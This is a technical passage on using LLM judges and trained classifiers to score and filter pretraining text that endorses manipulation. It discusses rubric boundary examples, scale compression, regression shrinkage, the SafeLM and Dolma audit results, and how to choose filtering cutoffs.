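### Examples at the boundaries

Typical examples teach a judge little, because F would get a high score under almost any rubric. Pairs that fall on either side of a boundary are more useful, especially if they differ in only one respect:

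| Boundary | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | A company history reports that agents invented rival buyers and that a court fined the firm | The same history mentions the invented buyers as part of a busy day |
| 1 and 2 | A retired agent recalls inventing a buyer and moves on to another story | The agent adds that it was a clever piece of work |
| 2 and 3 | The agent calls it clever | The agent advises young colleagues to try it |
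| 3 and 4 | A guide tells managers to exaggerate a deadline so that a report arrives early | It tells them to set impossible deadlines until an employee resigns, and supplies a schedule |
| 4 and 5 | One page explains how to do this to an employee | A whole chapter explains how to find employees who can't afford to leave and do it to them |

D also needs a pair of examples, since honest advice can look much like it. "Get a second offer and mention it" scores 0, while "mention a second offer, whether or not you have one" scores 3.

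The examples in the prompt shouldn't appear among the documents used to check the judge, or the check will partly measure copying. Huynh and colleagues excluded their prompt examples when they ran the same check. The list of examples also has to stay reasonably short, because they found that more complex rubrics tended to lower the judge's agreement with people.

### Polite wording, mixed texts and quotations

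To handle euphemism, the rubric can require the judge to restate the advice in terms of what the reader would do, to whom, and what would happen to that person, and then score the restatement. In E, "protecting the performance culture" might become "stop inviting her to meetings, tell colleagues to avoid her and wait for her to resign". A suspicious judge could use this step to find cruelty in any management guide, so the restatement should contain only steps that appear in the text. A guide that recommends regular feedback, a written improvement plan and then dismissal is harsh, but it recommends no deception, and the employee gets a fair account of what is happening.

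Mixed documents need a rule for disclaimers. A reasonable one is that later text cancels a recommendation only if it rejects that particular tactic. Under this rule, a manual that recommends manipulative tactics still endorses them even if its last page advises readers to "always act with integrity". A column that calls the invented bid a good idea, then explains that it ruined two of the columnist's deals and that nobody should try it, scores 0.

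A judge can apply this rule only if it sees both passages. If it reads whole documents while the corpus classifier reads short chunks, the classifier may get a page of B that describes a scam with the label 0, and a nearly identical page of F with the label 5. Labelling chunks of the length the classifier reads would base each label on the same text the classifier gets. But the judge would then miss the warnings on B's next page and might score the scam page as endorsement. Giving the judge the surrounding pages and asking it to label only the chunk would let it take those warnings into account, but the classifier would still lack the context needed to tell the two pages apart.

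Judges should score quoted speech by how the writer uses it. If a reporter quotes a swindler's boast about his methods and then interviews his victims, the article is a 0. If a sales manual prints the same boast as advice from a top performer, the manual endorses it. An interview that prints the boast without comment is closer to level 1, and judges will probably disagree about it as they do about C.

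Excluding ordinary advertising takes the most care, because a corpus contains so much of it. An advertisement that calls a café the best in town is a 0, and so is one with a fake countdown clock, because neither recommends manipulation to its reader. A guide that recommends fake clocks to shop owners is a 3, and one that recommends announcing a real deadline is a 0. Minder and colleagues gave their model the rule that marketing language is not deception. That rule is too broad here because it could also exempt the guide to fake clocks. A narrower rule would exempt text that sells something to its reader, but score text that teaches its reader how to sell.

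Legality is a poor test for counting a tactic as manipulation or ruling it out. Inventing a rival bid may be lawful in one negotiation and fraudulent in another, and the law on pressuring staff to quit varies between countries. A judge scoring a web page would have to guess the jurisdiction, when it only needs to determine whether the advice works by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness.

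## Whether judges and classifiers use the whole scale

A rubric can define six levels of endorsement, but the judge may not use all of them. If a judge gives the negotiation column (D), the management guide (E) and the sales manual (F) a 3 each, the scale separates them no better than a yes/no label would. This is label compression, in which scores crowd into a few levels and different documents get the same label. A scorer can also use every level but assign them wrongly, for example by giving a bus timetable a 5. Either fault can arise when the judge labels a sample, and again when the corpus classifier is trained to copy those labels.

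### Six judges on three scales

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* tests whether the range of the scale matters. Twelve graduate students and six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six datasets, 25 from each, covering toxicity, moral choices, sentence similarity, truthfulness, answers to open-ended questions, and news summaries.

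They measured agreement by the intraclass correlation (ICC), which in simplified form is

ICC = *V*ᵢₜₑₘₛ / (*V*ᵢₜₑₘₛ + *V*ᵣₐₜₑᵣₛ + *V*ₑᵣᵣₒᵣ)

The first variance measures how much the items truly differ, the second measures how much some raters score higher than others overall, and the third is what remains. If a judge scores everything a level too high, the ICC falls but the Spearman correlation doesn't change. The table compares the students' average score for each item with the models' average.

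| Scale | ICC between people and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement with the students was highest on the shortest scale, but not by much. It was lowest on the middle one, so the results don't show that agreement falls steadily as the range grows. The choice of judge mattered more. On the 0-to-5 scale, agreement was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for a small Mistral model.

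This study compared scales with different numeric ranges, but raters could use fractions on all of them, so a judge on the 0-to-5 scale could answer 2.7. It therefore doesn't settle how many levels a rubric should have. It also had no yes/no condition, so it can't show whether six levels are better than two. Neither task tested detailed anchors, because the toxicity prompt listed factors to consider without describing any level, and the prompt for open-ended answers named score bands from "Poor" to "Excellent" but didn't describe them.

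Agreement among the judges depended heavily on the task. On the 0-to-5 scale, the ICC for the panel of six was 0.963 for toxicity and 0.957 for moral choices, but 0.632 for open-ended answers and 0.573 for summaries. The pooled ICC for all 150 items was 0.944, which hides the two weak results, a problem the paper calls a "reliability illusion".

These figures appear to describe the average of six judges, which is more reliable than a single judge. If *R* is the reliability of an average over *k* judges, the reliability of one judge is

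*R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*)

This gives 0.81 for toxicity, 0.79 for moral choices, 0.22 for open-ended answers and 0.18 for summaries. A developer who labels hundreds of thousands of pages will often use one judge to save money, and should expect the lower figures.

Scoring endorsement of manipulation probably falls somewhere between these tasks. As with moral choices, the judge has to decide whether someone approves of a bad act. But the moral-choice items contained a short scenario and one explicit option, while a judge reading E has to work out what the guide recommends before scoring it.

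*PersistBench* (2026) compared rubrics with 5 to 10 points, using three judges and 30 samples, and the judges agreed most on the 5-point rubric. Exact matches are easier with fewer options, but the judges' scores also varied least on that rubric after an adjustment for its length. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reports that judges' scores change when researchers reverse the numbering of the levels and then convert the scores back. If only the descriptions of the levels mattered, the scores would change no more than they usually do between runs. Every judge was affected to some degree, and GPT-4o mini showed the largest effect on three tests.

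Maini and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini as the judge for SafeLM. In their rubric, a higher "safety score" means less safe text, so a judge could easily confuse the direction of the scale. A developer scoring endorsement could check for this by rescoring a few hundred documents with the scale reversed and counting how many labels change.

### Where judges crowd their scores

LLM judges tend to give essays marks towards the middle of the scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) includes essays from a Brazilian exam marked from 0 to 1,000. On average, the judges gave the weakest fifth of essays 62 points more than the human markers did, and the strongest fifth 216 points fewer.

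Some of this gap would appear even with perfect judges. Human marks are noisy, so the highest-marked essays include some that the first marker overrated, and a second marker would usually score those lower. Rao and Callison-Burch allowed for this by comparing judges with human raters on essays by learners of English. The judges' scores rose by 0.14 to 0.54 of a level, depending on the trait, for each one-level rise in the reference label. One person's rating rose by only 0.44 to 0.54 of a level for each one-level rise in another person's rating of the same essay. Noise can therefore explain much of the flattening, but not a rise as small as 0.14. The comparison favours the judges, because their reference label combined two ratings and so was less noisy.

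Judges can also give scores that cluster near the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes judges that rated chatbot answers on a 10-point scale. They often gave more than 8 to the answers people preferred and only slightly less to the answers people rejected, and many answers tied. The paper suggests that most answers look good to a judge that has nothing to compare them with.

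Most of a corpus is harmless, so a judge that gives most documents a 0 on a harm scale isn't necessarily at fault. It is compressing the scale only if it gives the same score to documents that people would put at different levels. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes that the evidence for judges avoiding extreme scores comes almost entirely from tasks such as summarising and dialogue, so it may not apply to rating harm.

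Maini and colleagues found the opposite problem when they tried several small language models as safety scorers on 128 web pages. The LLaMA models often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that both GPT-4o mini and human reviewers had scored 0. One was a student's description of robotic sunglasses, which opened with a joke about a "massive glowing ball" in the sky. A LLaMA model gave it a 4 for suggesting self-harm and possible exposure to radiation. Another LLaMA model gave a regional climate forecast a 3 for "Financial Advice and Harmful Activity". A small Qwen model gave a page of Christmas worksheets a 3 for illegal activity.

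The output format may have contributed to the high scores. The LLaMA models failed to produce the required format about a quarter of the time, so the researchers started each reply for them. As a result, the models couldn't reason before filling in the fields. Maini and colleagues noticed the high scores after making this change, but they don't report testing whether it caused them. These models are also old and small. A current judge probably wouldn't mistake the sun for a radiation hazard, but it might still score an honest guide to closing a sale too high because sales guides often mention urgency and pressure.

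### Judges rating manipulative replies

Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on manipulation itself in *But what is your honest answer?* They wrote 40 questions for each of 13 kinds of manipulation, such as false credentials and invented scarcity. A small model, Gemma 2 2B, answered each question twice, once normally and once after being told to manipulate the reader. They dropped four kinds in which the two answers were hard to tell apart. A judge then rated how manipulative each answer was on its own, from 0 to 10.

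The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen manipulative answer scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. GPT-4.1 reached 0.846, compared with 0.5 for random scoring.

GPT-4.1's AUROC averaged 0.893 when calculated separately for each kind of manipulation, higher than when all kinds were pooled. This suggests that the same score means different things for different kinds of manipulation. A 3 might be a normal score for a harmless answer about a sale, and a high one for an answer with faked expertise. A developer who applies one cutoff to a whole corpus would have the same problem.

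In one example, a judge used very little of its scale. The question was whether a "growth mindset" is the key to professional success, and the manipulative answer cited a survey in which 92% of experts supposedly agreed that it was crucial. The smallest GPT-4.1 model gave this answer a 2 and the ordinary answer a 1. When it could also read a more honest version of the manipulative answer, it gave the manipulative answer a 7. Across all the answers, adding an honest version raised GPT-4.1's AUROC to 0.911 but lowered the smallest model's from 0.813 to 0.730, so a weak judge may do worse with more to compare. Web pages also don't come with honest versions for a judge to compare them with.

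People disagreed about these answers too. When three people ranked each manipulative answer against the ordinary one and a corrected one, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.23. Yet 77% of individual rankings put the manipulative answer above the ordinary one (Eshuijs et al.). People mostly agreed on which of those two ranked higher but not on how the particular answers compared, which is a bad sign for a scale with several levels.

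These results apply only partly to web pages, because the study scored chatbot replies. The manipulative replies target their own reader, while D openly tells its reader to deceive someone else. D might be easier to catch because advice has to state the tactic. The study also used a sample in which half the replies were manipulative. If scores for manipulative and other texts followed bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.846, a threshold that flagged half the manipulative texts would also flag about 7.5% of the others. If one text in a hundred were manipulative, only about 6% of the flagged texts would be manipulative.

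### Why regression pulls scores inward

Even a corpus classifier trained on good labels can lose the ends of the scale. Suppose that the judge gives documents like E a 5 in 60% of readings and a 0 in the other 40%, and that the classifier can't tell these documents apart. A classifier trained by regression looks for the prediction *x* with the smallest average squared error:

0.6(5 − *x*)² + 0.4*x*²

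The slope of this expression is 2*x* − 6, which is zero at *x* = 3, so the classifier predicts 3, a level the judge never chose. On the illustrative endorsement scale, a 3 means a mild tactic, although the readings that produced it were "exploits vulnerable people" and "no endorsement".

The same thing happens wherever labels are noisy. The best a regression can do is predict the average label for similar documents, and averages vary less than single labels. For the best regression,

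spread of predictions = *r* × spread of labels

where *r* is the correlation between predictions and labels and the spread is the standard deviation. With *r* = 0.8, the predictions cover a fifth less of the scale. The top level suffers most because errors there can go only downwards. To round to 5, a prediction has to reach 4.5. If the only other reading is 0, the judge has to give such documents a 5 at least 90% of the time.

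Hugging Face publishes results for each level of its FineWeb-Edu classifier, which works by regression. These are the shares of pages at each of the judge's levels that the classifier put at the same level:

| Judge's level | Pages | Share the classifier matched |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,694 | 49% |
| 1 | 26,512 | 84% |
| 2 | 10,322 | 61% |
| 3 | 3,407 | 50% |
| 4 | 807 | 35% |
| 5 | 125 | 1% |

The published figures imply that the classifier put about three pages at level 5 and was right about one of them. The judge had already put most pages at level 1, and the classifier bunched the scores even more closely. A similar classifier for endorsement might well put F at 3 or 4.

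### How SafeLM's training pushes scores up

Maini and colleagues avoided this shrinkage by training their classifier to choose among six separate classes. For the documents that get a 5 in 60% of readings, such a classifier can assign a probability of 0.6 to level 5 and 0.4 to level 0, and then choose 5. But the usual loss for separate classes ignores their order, so it penalizes mistaking a 5 for a 0 no more than mistaking it for a 4. The classifier also chooses a rare level only when that level is the most likely, so it would always choose 0 for documents that get a 5 in 30% of readings and a 0 in the rest.

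The 100-fold weight that their larger classifiers give every example scored above 0 counters this, but it can also make a classifier choose level 5 for documents that the judge only occasionally scores 5 by mistake. If the judge scores a group of similar documents 0 in 98% of readings and 5 in the other 2%, the classifier gives level 5 a probability of 2 / 2.98, or 67%, and chooses it. A regression without the extra weight would have predicted 0.1. The weight doesn't favour level 5 over level 1, since it is the same for every unsafe level.

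The choice of training examples contributed to the same effect. Maini and colleagues describe adding 9,000 examples from toxic sources, a third of them from the forum 4chan, to 30,000 ordinary web pages, so harmful text was probably far more common in training than it is on the web.

Scores rise further when each document gets the score of its worst chunk, and when the higher of the classifier's and a Qwen model's scores is kept, even if neither scorer is biased. If a document deserves a 2 and two scorers each independently give it a 1, 2 or 3 with equal chance, the higher of their scores averages 2.44.

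Taking the higher score finds more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Suppose each scorer catches 70% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, with independent mistakes. Together they catch 91% and wrongly flag 9.75%. In a corpus where 1% of documents are harmful, precision falls from 12% to 9%. Maini and colleagues accepted that trade, and in their comparison the combined scorer gave higher scores to many pages that GPT-4o mini had labeled 0. This trade is worse for a developer who wants to remove F and keep D, because the top scores are no longer reliable.

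### A re-check of the high scores

Minder and colleagues ran the SafeLM classifier over the Dolma 3 mix, an open corpus, and treated documents scoring 3 or higher as harmful. They then had Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, rescore 975 documents from level 5 and 1,000 from levels 3 and 4.

| Level | Share of documents | Result of the re-check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.4% | No check |
| 1 | 9.7% | No check |
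| 2 | 8.2% | No check |
| 3 | 2.7% | Opus lowered 85% |
| 4 | 1.0% | Opus lowered 98% |
| 5 | 1.0% | Opus confirmed 2.7% and scored 61% at 0 or 1 |

The typical false alarms at level 5 were records of who owns a web address, lists of piracy keywords, spam written for search engines, chemical safety sheets and computer code. None of these is a borderline case of harm. The ownership records may have scored 5 partly because the rubric puts publishing personal details without consent at that level. The others look more like text that was rare in the classifier's training data.

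The second scorer can't have caused the false alarms, because Minder and colleagues describe running only the classifier. They used the larger version, and Maini and colleagues report using the weight of 100 for their larger classifiers. That weight is a plausible cause, but nobody has tested this by retraining the classifier without it.

A fairly small error rate can produce a precision as low as 2.7%. If Opus is right, the severe documents found at level 5 make up about 0.027% of the corpus, so a classifier that wrongly gives a 5 to one document in a hundred will flag far more wrong documents than right ones. Some lowering of scores was also inevitable, because documents picked for their high scores include many that scored high by mistake. Even so, a scorer with a false-alarm rate near 1% is little use for finding text this rare.

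The audit's reference scores come from Opus, another language model. Opus may be too lenient or apply the rubric differently, and Minder and colleagues report no human check of its scores. The audit also can't show whether a mistake started with the classifier or with GPT-4o mini, whose labels the classifier was trained to copy. Running GPT-4o mini on the same 1,975 documents would help separate the two. If GPT-4o mini also gave the ownership records a 5, the developer should fix the rubric it was given. Otherwise, the developer should fix the classifier's training.

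The bigger gap is below level 3, where nobody checked the classifier's scores. Of the 1,000 documents at levels 3 and 4, Opus moved only three up to 5, so level 5 holds roughly 71% of the severe documents among those scored 3 or higher. But 95% of the corpus scored below 3. If one in 10,000 of those documents is severe, level 5 holds only 57% of all severe documents, and if one in 1,000 is, it holds 20%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 random documents from below level 3, because finding no severe documents among *n* random ones shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

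This gap matters more for manipulation than for safety in general. Polite advice such as D and E seems to be the text most likely to score 0 or 1, so an audit of only high scores would miss it. Minder and colleagues could tolerate false alarms because they added a short ethical comment to each high-scoring document, which does little damage when the text is harmless.

### Statistics that hide the problem

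A single accuracy figure can hide both kinds of fault. In a hypothetical corpus of 10,000 documents, 9,900 should score 0 and 20 should score at each level from 1 to 5. A scorer that gets all the zeros right but gives every endorsement a 2 would be about 99% accurate. So would a scorer that gets every endorsement right but gives a 5 to 1% of the harmless documents.

| Measure | Gives every endorsement a 2 | Gives 1% of harmless text a 5 |
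|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| AUROC for any endorsement | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Documents at 5 that it scores 5 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Documents it scores 5 that deserve it | It gives no 5s | 20 of 119 |

Exact accuracy is nearly useless here because a program that gave every document a 0 would also score 99%. AUROC measures only how often endorsements rank above other documents, so the first scorer's compression doesn't affect it. The second scorer's false alarms barely lower it because they involve so few of the harmless documents.

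Weighted kappa does better because it penalises large mistakes more than small ones. In its usual form it is

κ = 1 − Σ(*i* − *j*)²*O*ᵢⱼ / Σ(*i* − *j*)²*E*ᵢⱼ

where *O*ᵢⱼ is the number of documents that deserve level *i* and got level *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. A 0 that comes out as 5 counts 25 times as much as a 0 that comes out as 1, which is why the second scorer does badly. But the first scorer separates zeros from endorsements, so it still gets 0.80, generally considered a very good result, although it can't tell D from F. Computing weighted kappa on the 100 endorsements alone gives 0, because the scorer's answers there never vary.

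*LLM Judges as Raters* warns that neither weighted kappa nor correlation shows whether a judge is harsher or more lenient than human markers. The judges' correlations with human markers all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, although one judge averaged 30 points above the human scale and another 189 below it.

Per-level tables are much harder to misread. In a confusion table with the correct levels as rows and the scorer's levels as columns, compression shows up as a crowded column, and over-scoring shows up as texts that should score 0 in the columns for 4 or 5. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) similarly recommends reporting how often a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects on each checklist item, measured against trusted labels, instead of a single reliability figure for the whole rubric. That single figure depends partly on which texts the judge scored.

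Even a full table can mislead if its reference labels measure something different from what the judge rates. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found relatively low correlations between judges and human labels for toxicity, possibly because the human labels recorded the share of people who called a comment toxic rather than how toxic it was. A judge that rated severity perfectly would look inaccurate against those labels. A developer would make the same mistake by averaging several people's yes/no answers about endorsement and using the result to check a scale of seriousness.

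### Would a yes/no label have avoided these errors?

Yes/no labels hide small disagreements between a classifier and its judge. The FineWeb-Edu classifier disagrees with its judge about the exact level of 29% of pages. If both sets of scores are converted to yes/no labels at a cut of 3, they disagree on only 5.3%. The conversion doesn't improve the classifier, which still puts the same pages on the wrong side of the cut. A classifier that always answered "no" would disagree with the judge on only 9.3% of pages.

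The worst errors would probably have remained with yes/no labels. A judge that gives the robotic sunglasses page a 4 for self-harm would very likely also answer yes if asked whether the page is harmful. The ownership records and chemical safety sheets would become false positives, and a factor of 100 on the positive examples would inflate a yes/no classifier in the same way. An audit would still find the false positives, since Opus could answer no as easily as 0, but it couldn't show whether they were completely harmless or had fallen just short of counting as harmful.

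Grades can also reveal a possible problem before any audit. In the Dolma 3 mix, the classifier put as many documents at level 5 as at level 4. Serious harm could be that common, but the flat count at the top of the scale is a reason to read a few of those documents. A single figure of 4.7% harmful would not have shown this pattern.

A yes/no label avoids one distortion of regression on grades. If a judge grades the same document 5 on some readings and 0 on the others, regression puts it at or above a cutoff of 4 only when at least 80% of the readings are 5. A yes/no classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags the document once half the readings are yes. A developer can reproduce either rule by moving the threshold, but can easily overlook how strict the regression rule is.

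Some evidence also suggests that judges can apply yes/no labels about as consistently as people do. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a judge model decided whether chatbot replies committed a particular violation. The judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), close to the people's agreement with one another. But the judge knew which violation to look for, and the figures imply that violations made up either roughly a third or roughly two thirds of the replies, far from the share to expect in a corpus. Minder and colleagues got lower agreement when their judge gave yes/no verdicts on whether generated comments were good enough. After about 50 prompt revisions, the judge agreed with human reviewers about 80% of the time (kappa 0.55), and rerunning the same prompt could change kappa by about 0.13.

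None of these studies had the same judge label the same documents under both a yes/no rubric and a graded one. A yes/no label would probably settle disagreements about whether F is a 4 or a 5, but not the disagreement about E. If the judge gives a document like E a 5 in 60% of readings and a 0 in the rest, the yes/no label would be yes in about 60% of readings. A classifier trained on those labels would output about 0.6, which describes the split correctly. A regression model trained on the graded scores would output about 3, which makes E look like a mild case.

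## Where to put the cut, and which documents it removes

Where a developer sets the cut determines how much text is removed, but only partly which text. Two filters can each remove 5% of a corpus and still remove mostly different documents. One reason is the form of the judge's labels, which can be graded or yes/no.

### What each cut removes

When Minder and colleagues ran the SafeLM classifier over the Dolma 3 mix, the amount of text scoring above the cut changed quickly as the cut moved, and most of the high scores were false alarms.

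| Cut | Share of documents removed | Added by lowering the cut to this level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 1.0 points |
| 4 | 2.0% | 1.0 points |
| 3 | 4.7% | 2.7 points |
| 2 | 12.9% | 8.2 points |
| 1 | 22.6% | 9.7 points |

With whole-number levels, the share of the corpus removed changes in jumps. Suppose a developer can remove up to 8% of the corpus. Removing every document at level 3 or higher takes out less than that, but including level 2 takes out far more. The developer could reach 8% by removing only a random 40% of the level 2 documents, but chance would then determine which of them stay.

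The jumps come from rounding scores to whole levels, so a continuous score avoids them. SafeLM's classifier produces a probability for each level, which lets a developer rank documents by their probability-weighted average level and remove the top 8%. A yes/no classifier's output is also continuous and can be used in the same way to remove any chosen share of the corpus. But removing exactly the chosen share doesn't guarantee removing the right documents. The judge gave every document at level 2 the same label, so the classifier never learned which of them are worse. It orders documents within that level mostly by how much they resemble documents at other levels.

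These shares count documents, not tokens. Documents at level 3 or higher make up 4.7% of the documents but 5.5% of the tokens in the 500-billion-token corpus that Minder and colleagues trained on. Part of the gap may arise because that corpus repeats some documents, while the document shares count each one once. The gap could be wider for manipulation if long documents get the score of their worst chunk, because a book is more likely than a short post to contain a bad passage.

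The shares also come from a general safety scale, on which swearing, sex and crime reports all raise the score. A scale for endorsement of manipulation would give different shares. If 1% of documents endorsed manipulation, with levels 1 to 5 equally common among them, and the scoring were accurate, a cut at 1 would remove 1.0% of documents and a cut at 5 would remove 0.2%. If level 1 also covered fiction that shows manipulation without comment, as it does on the illustrative scale, lowering the cut from 2 to 1 might more than double the amount of text removed.

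### The six documents under each cut

On the illustrative scale, the news report (A) and the textbook chapter (B) score 0, the con man's scene (C) scores 1, the negotiation column (D) 3, the management guide (E) 4 and the sales manual (F) 5. The cuts then sort them like this:

| Filter | Removes | Keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Cut at 1 | C, D, E, F | A, B |
| Cut at 3 | D, E, F | A, B, C |
| Cut at 4 | E, F | A, B, C, D |
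| Yes/no flag | D, E, F | A, B, C |

The position of the cut affects only whether C and D are removed. A cut that removes C would also remove crime novels, film scripts and a good deal of biography. Tips like D may well be the most common form of manipulative advice, so a cut at 4 could remove every cruel manual in the corpus and still leave most of the endorsements.

The yes/no flag and the cut at 3 agree on every document except the memoir about the widow's savings, which only the flag removes.

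Moving the cut doesn't correct a wrong label. If the judge misses E's euphemisms and scores it 0, E stays in the corpus at every cut in the table, and probably under the flag as well. B, the textbook, scores 4 on the SafeLM rubric, so raising the cut from 3 to 4 would still remove it.

### Two routes to a yes/no filter

A developer can build a yes/no filter by asking the judge for yes/no labels, or by asking for grades and then applying a cutoff. The two methods can remove different documents even if the developer sets both to remove the same number.

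One reason is that a judge may answer the two questions differently. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* by having four small open models rate how relevant passages were to a search query, once with a yes/no label and once on a scale from 0 to 3, and comparing the ratings with human grades on the same 0 to 3 scale. A grade of 2 or 3 conventionally counts as relevant. When asked for a yes or no, the models called between 19% and 45% of passages relevant when people hadn't, depending on the model and the set of queries. This error was less common when the researchers cut the models' grades at 2 instead.

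The grades contained many errors, but many of them did not change the yes/no label at that cut. Irrelevant passages often got a middle grade but rarely the top one. When a passage is unclear, a judge using the scale can give it a 1, which the cut turns into a no, while a judge with only two options has to choose yes or no. Wording may explain part of the difference, because the scale labels a grade of 1 as "Related", and a judge asked only whether a passage is "relevant" could reasonably say yes to a related one.

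The same could happen to C. A judge who finds the scene slightly too sympathetic to its con man can give it a 1 on a graded scale, and a cut at 3 keeps it. The same judge might answer yes if asked for a yes/no label, which would remove it. This is a guess, because the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters and judged relevance to a query, not approval of manipulation.

The routes also differ because their classifiers rank documents differently. In the earlier example, a yes/no classifier gave D a 0.95 chance of endorsement and F a 0.70 chance. Suppose both probabilities are accurate and a corpus contains 1,000 pages like D and 1,000 like F, but the developer can remove only 1,000 pages. Pages that don't endorse manipulation score 0.

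| | Yes/no labels | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Score for pages like D | 0.95 | 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 |
| Score for pages like F | 0.70 | 0.70 × 5 = 3.50 |
| Pages removed | All those like D | All those like F |
| Real endorsements among them | 950, all mild | 700, all cruel |
| Wrong removals | 50 | 300 |

The two filters remove the same number of pages, with no overlap. The yes/no filter makes fewer mistakes, while the graded filter removes pages with worse advice. A developer who has a probability for each level of the graded scale can choose either result, because adding the probabilities of levels 3 to 5 gives the yes/no ranking.

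Existing filters of the two types select quite different documents. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) used one of each to select the 29 billion highest-ranked tokens from 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which was trained on grades, changed the mix of topics more, while the two-class filter from *DataComp-LM* kept far more writing about entertainment and games, and more comment sections and creative writing. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compares the pages that the same two classifiers rate highly in one Common Crawl snapshot, and finds that the two sets share only 368 of their top 1,000 websites.

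The form of the labels can't fully explain this disagreement. One classifier targets teaching material and the other targets text that resembles instructions and forum explanations, so they would probably select different documents even if both had been trained on grades.

### When removing a document is worth it

The right cut depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a document endorses manipulation, *W* the cost of removing a harmless document and *M* the cost of missing an endorsement. Removing the document costs (1 − *p*)*W* on average, and keeping it costs *pM*. Removal is cheaper when

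*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If keeping a document that endorses manipulation is as bad as removing a harmless one, the developer should remove every document with more than a 50% chance of endorsing manipulation. If keeping an endorsement is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%.

A low cut makes sense when false alarms do little harm, as was the case for Minder and colleagues, who only added comments to flagged pages. A developer who deletes flagged pages loses more data with each false alarm and needs a higher cut.

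The rule works only if *p* is a real probability, and a classifier's output often isn't. With a weight of 100 on positive examples, for instance, a 10% threshold corresponds to an output of about 0.92. The judge's own certainty is no substitute, because in the yes/no task, every model that Yu and colleagues tested on search results was on average over 95% confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. A safer method is to group documents by the classifier's output, have people label a sample from each group, and use the share of endorsements they find as *p*.

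The best cut can be far from 0.5, and it varies by classifier. When Mendu and colleagues tuned cuts for two existing toxicity classifiers on their own data, the best was 0.4 for Perspective API, a widely used commercial tool, and 0.05 for HateBERT, a model for detecting hate speech. Even a tuned cut may not suit a corpus, because developers usually tune on data with a much higher share of harmful pages than the web has.

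Rarity makes the choice harder. Suppose that 1% of documents endorse manipulation and that a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. In 100,000 documents,

- 1,000 endorse manipulation, and the filter removes 900 of them
- 99,000 don't, and the filter removes 4,950 of them

Precision is 900 / 5,850, or about 15%, so the filter deletes 5.5 harmless documents for each endorsement it catches. It still reduces the share of endorsements in the corpus from 1% to about 0.1%. To raise precision to 50% without losing recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9%.

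A filter with 15% precision is better than no filter if missing an endorsement is more than 5.5 times as bad as losing a harmless page. The cut may still be in the wrong place, because 15% is an average over everything the filter removes, and endorsements are probably more common among the highest scores than near the cut. If documents are worth removing only when at least 10% of them endorse manipulation, and only 3% of those just above the cut do, the developer should raise the cut, even though the filter as a whole is better than no filter.

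*M* also varies with seriousness. Suppose that missing a page like D is as bad as losing one harmless page, and missing a page like F is as bad as losing 20. The threshold for D is then 50%, and the threshold for F is 1/21, or about 5%. A page with a 40% chance of being like D should therefore stay, and a page with a 10% chance of being like F should go. Any threshold on a yes/no output that removes the second page also removes the first, because the first ranks higher. A graded scale can keep the first page and remove the second, and so can separate labels for stance and seriousness.

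It is not known how much harm comes from keeping a document that endorses manipulation, or from removing one that doesn't. The harm per document is also unlikely to be constant, because losing one honest negotiation guide out of thousands matters less than losing most of them.

### SafeLM's scorers at two cuts

Maini and colleagues compared ten ways of scoring safety by how many of the judge's unsafe documents each one caught at cuts of 1 and 3. Two of the ten give only a yes or no: a profanity checker and Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to screen chatbot conversations.

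| Scorer | F1 over six levels | Recall at a cut of 1 | Recall at a cut of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker (yes/no) | – | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard (yes/no) | – | 10% | 26% |
| gte-base classifier | 0.41 | 77% | 68% |
| gte-large classifier | 0.45 | 89% | 66% |
| Arctic-embed-m classifier | 0.40 | 80% | 57% |
| Arctic-embed-l classifier | 0.44 | 88% | 54% |
| multilingual-e5-large classifier | 0.39 | 92% | 52% |
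| LLaMA 3.1-8B with the rubric | 0.33 | 90% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B with the rubric | 0.35 | 89% | 52% |
| Higher score of Qwen and gte-base | 0.36 | 95% | 75% |

The best scorer at one cut can be among the worst at the other. The e5 classifier has the highest recall of any single scorer at a cut of 1, but ties for the lowest recall of the graded scorers at a cut of 3. The 100-fold weight on unsafe examples may partly explain this, at least for the three larger classifiers (gte-large, Arctic-embed-l and e5). It moves documents off level 0, which raises recall at a cut of 1, but doesn't move them from level 2 to level 3. A developer should compare scorers at the cut they intend to use.

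The differences at a cut of 3 are also rather uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a test set that has only 151 documents at level 3 or higher. If that count is right, LLaMA's lead over the combined scorer is five documents.

F1 here is an average over the six levels, so the comparison doesn't show how much harmless text each scorer flags at either cut. A scorer that flagged everything would have perfect recall. LLaMA 3.1-8B does best at a cut of 3, but some of its recall must come from its tendency to score pages too high.

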